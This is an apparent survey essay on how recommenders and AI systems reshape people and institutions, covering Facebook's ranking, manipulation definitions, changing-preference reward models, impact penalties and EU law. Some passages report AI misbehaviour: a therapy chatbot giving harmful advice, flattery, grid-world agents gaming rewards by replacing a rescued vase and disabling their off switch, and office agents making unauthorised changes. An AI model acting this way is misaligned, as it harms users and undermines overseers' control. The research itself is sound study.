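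In a simple model of a market, participants change themselves to meet a company's standard, as creators might to get recommended. A monopoly has more power when its service is much better than the alternatives and when it can set a separate standard for each person. But if two companies offer equally good services, each one's power can fall to zero, because participants go wherever the standard is lower. News publishers in 2018 had no such alternative to Facebook. The Reuters Institute found that they were frustrated with it but still devoted most of their social media resources to it.

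In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the team recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On searches where Google normally shows advertisements or shopping boxes, adding them while moving the top result down cut its clicks by 66%.

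The team chose these changes because of a European case against Google. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had demoted rival price-comparison services and promoted its own. The experiment gives only a lower bound, since Google could make bigger changes. It also involved few people and measured what searchers clicked on, not what websites did to rank higher. Still, a site that could lose 42% of its clicks by falling one place has a strong reason to adapt to whatever Google rewards.

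### Text that models leave behind

Language models can change the text that people and later models learn from. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much text models already help write. Researchers used them on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, models had assisted with about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones.

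These figures don't show that the language itself has changed. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that a model's phrase becomes a norm only if people accept, reuse and come to expect it. For example, an office might save a model's letter as a template, and new staff might learn from it how such letters should sound. The template would keep influencing them even if the office stopped using the model and no model ever trained on the letters.

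Text written by models also enters later training data. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, points out that models therefore help make the world that later models learn to describe, and compares this to niche construction. The paper's main theorems treat the world as fixed at a given moment, so they don't show how strong this effect is. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research in which models trained indiscriminately on model output lost the rarer kinds of text. Other research found that adding machine text to human text, instead of replacing the human text, could prevent this.

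People who take suggestions from the same model may start to make more similar choices, even if they never meet. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment in which readers found stories written with a model's ideas more creative, but the stories were also more alike. In another experiment, a model's suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

It is uncertain whether this makes language as a whole less varied. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, notes that a word can become more common without driving out its alternatives. Words that ChatGPT favoured became more frequent in unscripted speech after its release. In an experiment, people who had seen a word in a chatbot's messages were more likely to use it later. But "delve", one of the best-known examples, later became less common in several kinds of podcast. People may have avoided it because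 it sounded like AI, but newer versions of the model also used it less, so the cause isn't clear.

Institutions could strengthen the effect by rewarding machine-written text. Suppose employers screened applications with a model that scored text in its own style higher. Applicants would have a reason to write with a similar model, and careers advisers to teach them how. This could happen even if the employers didn't want it or know about the bias.

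### Who is the agent?

Facebook's ranking program predicted how people would respond to posts, and staff decided how much each response counted. Nothing in the documents suggests that the program learned to make political parties angrier. If the parties became more negative, that was a by-product of the ranking.

The company is a better candidate for the agent. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, which gave the company a reason to keep it. This looks like an organisation learning to reshape its surroundings, though the tests don't show that outrage produced these results.

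By April 2020, Facebook staff had proposed fixes for the spread of false and divisive posts. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing one of them more widely but would not launch it if it significantly reduced interactions. The memo suggests that divisive posts were a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car in Bob's garage fire, and that the company tolerated them for the sake of engagement. Zuckerberg has said that promoting anger for profit would make no sense, because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

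Some results have no agent behind them. For example, if every party attacks its rivals because the others do, the campaign can become nastier than any of them wanted.

Lobbying is different, because people plan it. In June 2018, senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain that the new ranking hurt conservative posts. They were trying to change the algorithm, whereas publishers and parties had adapted to it. When a company lobbies for a law that lets it collect more data, its recommender may become more accurate, but the company's staff and lobbyists foresaw that benefit, so retraining the recommender would not stop them.

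### Could institutions drift away from people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power or intending to. Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines become better and cheaper at almost everything, including making decisions and keeping people company, institutions can grow without looking after people.

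Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that keeps human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that pressure in one area spreads to the others, so a state might be unable to correct what happens in the economy. They conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to human extinction, because people need substantial resources to live. They think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

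Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could begin with ordinary chatbot use. If people working with AI produced more than people working alone, but their work reflected human values less well, competition would still favour the AI-assisted work. The researchers' data show that some people act against their own values after consulting a chatbot, but not that these people outcompete others.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios are unrealistically simple because they assume uninterrupted technological progress and ignore how societies absorb and shape new technology. Facebook's history partly supports this objection, since employees, politicians and journalists complained about the 2018 change and the company eventually altered the ranking. But it took more than two years to reduce the weight of an angry reaction to zero. The people who complained had influence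 because Facebook needed staff, users and the goodwill of governments, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of influence to shrink.

The claim that institutions serve people only because they need them also seems too strong. Governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working and care for some who never could. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these people have votes, or relatives whose work the state still needs. The disagreement is then about whether votes and legal rights would remain effective in an economy that no longer needed most people's work, which no society has yet tested.

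Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them about the danger and help them avoid it. This might work if the systems also helped people reach and enforce agreements. Otherwise, good advice to each person could make the problem worse. A faithful adviser to one of the Spanish parties might still recommend attacking its opponents, because a party that stopped on its own would lose attention to the others.

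## When is influence unwanted?

Teachers change what students believe, good arguments change people's minds, and collision alarms make drivers brake. Few people object to these, so evidence that a recommender or chatbot changed its users doesn't show that it did anything wrong. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this rule would class a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn as manipulation.

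### Four features of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The maths program is designed to have an incentive to change people, yet it isn't manipulative, so an incentive isn't enough to make influence manipulative. An incentive isn't necessary either, since an untrained program acting at random could, very rarely, manipulate someone by accident. Incentives matter more for prevention, because they probably cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

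In this account, a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, so a definition that required intent would be hard to apply. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained usually wrote that its harmful advice was good for the user, so a system's stated reasons are weak evidence of its intent. But a definition that ignored intent would have odd results too. It would count a program as a manipulator even if the program misled someone only once, while trying actions at random during training.

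Influence is *covert* to the extent that people don't realise how a system is trying to change them. If people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when people accept it and coercion when they don't. On this view, manipulation has to be covert, but it doesn't have to involve lies. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a flight can tell you about real, recent plane crashes.

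It is hard to decide how much people must know about an influence before it stops being covert. Hardly anyone understands how their feed chooses posts, so almost every recommender is covert in some sense, including the good ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject covertness as a requirement, because people can know about a technique, and how it works, and still fall for it. The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support, since telling people that their advice came from an AI did not protect them. But those people may not have known that the AI was flattering them.

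Under one definition of *harm*, an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A doctor's honest but mistaken advice can do this without manipulating anyone. Influence can also seem manipulative when its results are good. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, partly because people don't make the effort to opt out. Many people welcome the extra donors, but the method bypasses people's judgement instead of appealing to it. When a system changes political beliefs, judging harm also requires deciding which beliefs are harmful, and people will disagree about that.

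### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of her preferences the assistant should serve.

Her earlier preferences favour refusing, but earlier preferences aren't always better. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the same thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

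Alice later prefers the fast food. Although people often judge better in hindsight, an assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well. Her satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the assistant had helped her, because the assistant had shaped it.

Ashton and Franklin argue that we also need to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that gradually changed this taste would be welcome. Someone else may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also care about how they change. They may welcome a new taste they acquired by exploring but resent one that a company gave them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders could warn people how an item might change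 them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They acknowledge that a recommender could get round this safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences first, and nobody knows how easy that would be.

Another standard is how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues meant the "natural" preferences in their simulation to capture this. The standard is a poor guide for people who would have become more extreme or more isolated on their own. "Without the system" is also unclear. For a recommender, it could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and whether a feed looks harmful may depend on which of these it is compared with.

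### A formal model of changing preferences

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the reward function change along with the person. They write it as

R_θ(s, a, s′),

which is the value of moving from state s to state s′ by action a, as judged by someone in cognitive state θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. One action can therefore have several values, one for each version of the person.

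In their main example, a program can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. The two versions of Bob value these actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the program acts three times, and Bob judges each action by the preferences he has at that moment. Doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The program therefore gets the highest total by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

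If the program acted only twice, doing nothing would score higher, 20 to 0. Looking further ahead can thus create an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple cases in which the system can change the person once, permanently. A system that looks far enough ahead gains by making the change if the average reward it can earn afterward is higher than the best it can earn without it. But short-sighted systems also have problems. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will keep choosing it.

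Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a counterexample to the idea of serving a person's initial preferences. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this by himself, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. He would hate being a poet, but a system that served his initial preferences would make him one and keep him one.

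Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the best behaviour, and each has a flaw:

| What the system maximises | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward judged by the person's preferences at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Reward judged by final preferences | Does the same, even if it acts only once |
| Reward judged by initial preferences | Makes Derek an unhappy poet |
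| Reward judged by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Also makes Derek a poet |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how preferences change | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The next reward only | Chooses clickbait |
| Reward judged by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Reward, provided that no version of the person does worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

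The last definition is the most cautious. It requires

total reward judged by θ ≥ total reward judged by θ if the system does nothing

for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach. Usual Bob gives the highest score to doing nothing, so this rule protects him. But it would also block a good deal of welcome influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she had exercised she would be glad of it, and would want the trainer to nudge her whenever she was tired. The cautious rule forbids the nudge because tired Diana objects.

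Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "usual", "energised" in place of "conspiracy theorist", and the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Any rule that uses only these numbers must therefore treat both cases alike. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana but the program should leave Bob alone, no such rule can get both right. This argument is stronger than the list of eight flaws because it also covers definitions nobody has thought of yet.

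One objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases. For example, conspiracy theories are usually false, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted to become more active. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on incomplete information, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for every situation. Their model also has no explicit way to represent what people think about a change in their own preferences, which is the information Ashton and Franklin want. So the result shows only that a system can't find the answer just by adding up how different versions of a person would rate its actions. It doesn't show that the two cases are morally alike or that the question has no answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

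### Penalties for changing too much

Designers could instead discourage unwanted changes of every kind without listing them. They can subtract an *impact penalty* from the reward:

reward − β × distance from a baseline.

The baseline is the state with which the agent's effects are compared, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that could break a vase by taking a shortcut. A suitable penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps. But if the agent's task is to make an omelette, the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

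Their measure of distance, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states:

distance = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, and the sum runs over all N states. For example, suppose that if the agent did nothing, it could still put a room into any of 100 arrangements. If it breaks a vase and that makes half of them impossible, the distance is 0.5, if we ignore how long each arrangement would take.

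*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. It penalises an action by

(λ/N) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect for the i-th of N other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the measure of power in Turner, Smith and colleagues' theorems, except that it counts any change, up or down. An agent that suddenly became able to do much more would pay a penalty too.

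The idea of such penalties is older, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already listed the choice of baseline as a challenge. Krakovna and colleagues used small grid worlds to show how much this choice matters. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

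The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This baseline solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, where it would break. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

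With a *stepwise* baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Both penalties then passed both tests, as well as a third in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. But doing nothing can be a bad standard. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, and spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when compared with a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative, from a 2021 blog post, that compares the agent's performance with what it would achieve by always handing the decision to a human.

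*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game built on the Game of Life. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects were measured by how much it disturbed green cells that didn't affect its reward. The penalty used only one other goal, which a program had generated from random exploration. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state limited side effects well in worlds that otherwise stayed still, but where new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty usually earned nothing. When the attainable utility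 penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjusted the penalty's strength after each result. The method kept violations close to a chosen rate in tests on coding tasks and text games, but it still needs a safe baseline action.

Choosing a baseline would be at least as hard for effects on people. A stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo its earlier actions, which is right when it has rescued a vase but wrong when a recommender has narrowed someone's taste. The measure of distance matters too. A tutor mainly adds to what a student can do, so a penalty only for losses would not discourage it from teaching, but a penalty for any change would. However, in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, some agents penalized only for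 losses disabled their own off switch, while those penalized for any change did not.

More fundamentally, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A chatbot could make someone dependent on it without losing any options of its own, so the penalty might miss the harm entirely.

A different approach is to check what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks such as moving a meeting or forwarding an email. For each task, it listed the changes the request permitted. For example, a request to move one meeting did not permit moving the rest of the series. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time, despite instructions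 to ask.

This method needs no baseline, but somebody has to write down the permissions for every task. That is practical for calendars and email. It would be much harder to list which of a person's beliefs a news feed is allowed to change.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

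This test considers harm and what people would have done otherwise, but not incentive. It also doesn't require a human to have intended the deception, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. Openness therefore matters in law much as it does in Carroll, Chan and colleagues' account.

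The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*. They can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A feed that slowly narrows someone's taste in music would probably fall outside the ban, as would most flattery.

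The Digital Services Act, another EU law, regulates recommenders whether or not they manipulate anyone. It came into full effect on 17 February 2024 (Pinsent Masons, *Recommender systems*). Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have for changing them (DSA Observatory, *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*). Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. These platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from the design of their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

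A right to switch only helps people who can find the option. The digital rights group EDRi argues in *DSA complaint Youtube* (March 2026) that YouTube breaks the law by making its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that switching may also come too late.

### Influence on institutions

A change to a platform's ranking can affect parties, newspapers and voters who want different things, so no single set of preferences can settle whether the change is welcome. It may be more useful to ask how it came about and what the people affected can do about it.

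Influence may be unwanted when the people it affects haven't consented to it. A driver who buys a collision alarm has agreed to its influence, but people who have never used Facebook still live under governments elected after campaigns on it. Requiring consent from everyone affected would be too strict, because a corrupt official could then veto a newspaper article exposing their corruption.

If people can't consent to a change in advance, they might still be able to contest it or leave. BuzzFeed and several political parties complained about Facebook's 2018 ranking, but Facebook decided how to respond. A party that left the platform would have lost attention to its rivals. An equally good alternative platform would have made leaving easier, as in Hardt and colleagues' model. But some useful rules work only if nobody can opt out. For example, Sweden could not let individual drivers stay on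 the left when it switched to driving on the right.

A change is also less worrying if people can reverse it, because they can then correct mistakes. But habits can outlast the rule that encouraged them, as may have happened after Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions. Some permanent changes are good, such as learning to read, which few adults could undo or would want to undo.

Finally, it matters how much control one organisation has. When a single company ranks thousands of publishers, its mistakes affect all of them at once, and it may be the only one able to correct them. Concentrated control is therefore a reason to examine a change more closely and to make it easier to contest. It doesn't show that the change is harmful, since a hospital that makes all its staff wash their hands also has concentrated control and uses it well. Influence can also do harm when nobody is in control,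 as when rival parties provoke one another.

### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to a collision alarm, a maths tutor for adults who asked to learn, a feed that narrows people's tastes, a chatbot that flatters its users, and a ranking change that makes political campaigns more negative. The last three are simplified versions of cases in earlier sections, and the table assumes that the effects are real. Many entries are judgements, and some would change if the details of the case were different.

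| Criterion | Collision alarm | Maths tutor | Narrowing feed | Flattering chatbot | Ranking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change people | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes, if trained on approval | Possible |
| Intent to change them | Yes, by its designers | Yes, by its designers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown for campaigns |
| Covert | No | No | Mostly | Yes | To most voters |
| Harmful | No | No | Depends on the person | Sometimes | Probably |
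| Earlier preferences | Approve | Approve | Unclear | Mixed | People disagree |
| Later preferences | Approve | Approve | May approve because of the change | Often approve | People disagree |
| Meta-preferences | Approve | Approve | Rarely asked | Object, if people want honest advice | People disagree |
| Without the system | More crashes | Less knowledge | Depends on the alternative | Depends on who else they would ask | Perhaps milder campaigns |
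| Loss of options | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if it damages friendships | Perhaps, for moderate parties |
| Within the AI Act's ban | No | No | Probably not | Only with significant harm | Probably not |
| Consent | Driver agrees | Student agrees | To the feed, not the narrowing | To the chat, not the flattery | Not from voters |
| Ability to contest or leave | Easy | Easy | Easier in the EU | Easy, but people may see no reason to | Hard |
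| Reversible | Yes | Mostly not, but welcome | Partly | Unknown | Slowly, if at all |
| Concentrated control | Low | Low | High on a large platform | High for a popular chatbot | High |

Incentive and intent are poor tests for telling these cases apart. The designers of the alarm and the tutor clearly mean to change what people do, while nobody has shown such intent behind the feed. Consent to the particular change and openness about it are better tests, because the alarm and the tutor have both and the other three cases lack at least one. Later approval is the least reliable test, because people often approve of the chatbot's flattery.

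The feed is the hardest case because someone who starts with a vague interest in games and ends up watching only chess may have found a passion or fallen into a rut, and the viewing records could look the same either way. The best evidence would come from asking the person what they had hoped for beforehand, and asking again after they have spent some time with a more varied feed. If they had asked for help specialising in chess, they would have wanted the feed to narrow.

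The tutor could become objectionable while still teaching the same subject to the same students. If its maker rewarded it for keeping subscribers, it might learn to make lessons enjoyable while leaving gaps that kept students coming back. Students who had agreed to learn maths might still give it good ratings, but they would not have agreed to be taught in a way that left those gaps.
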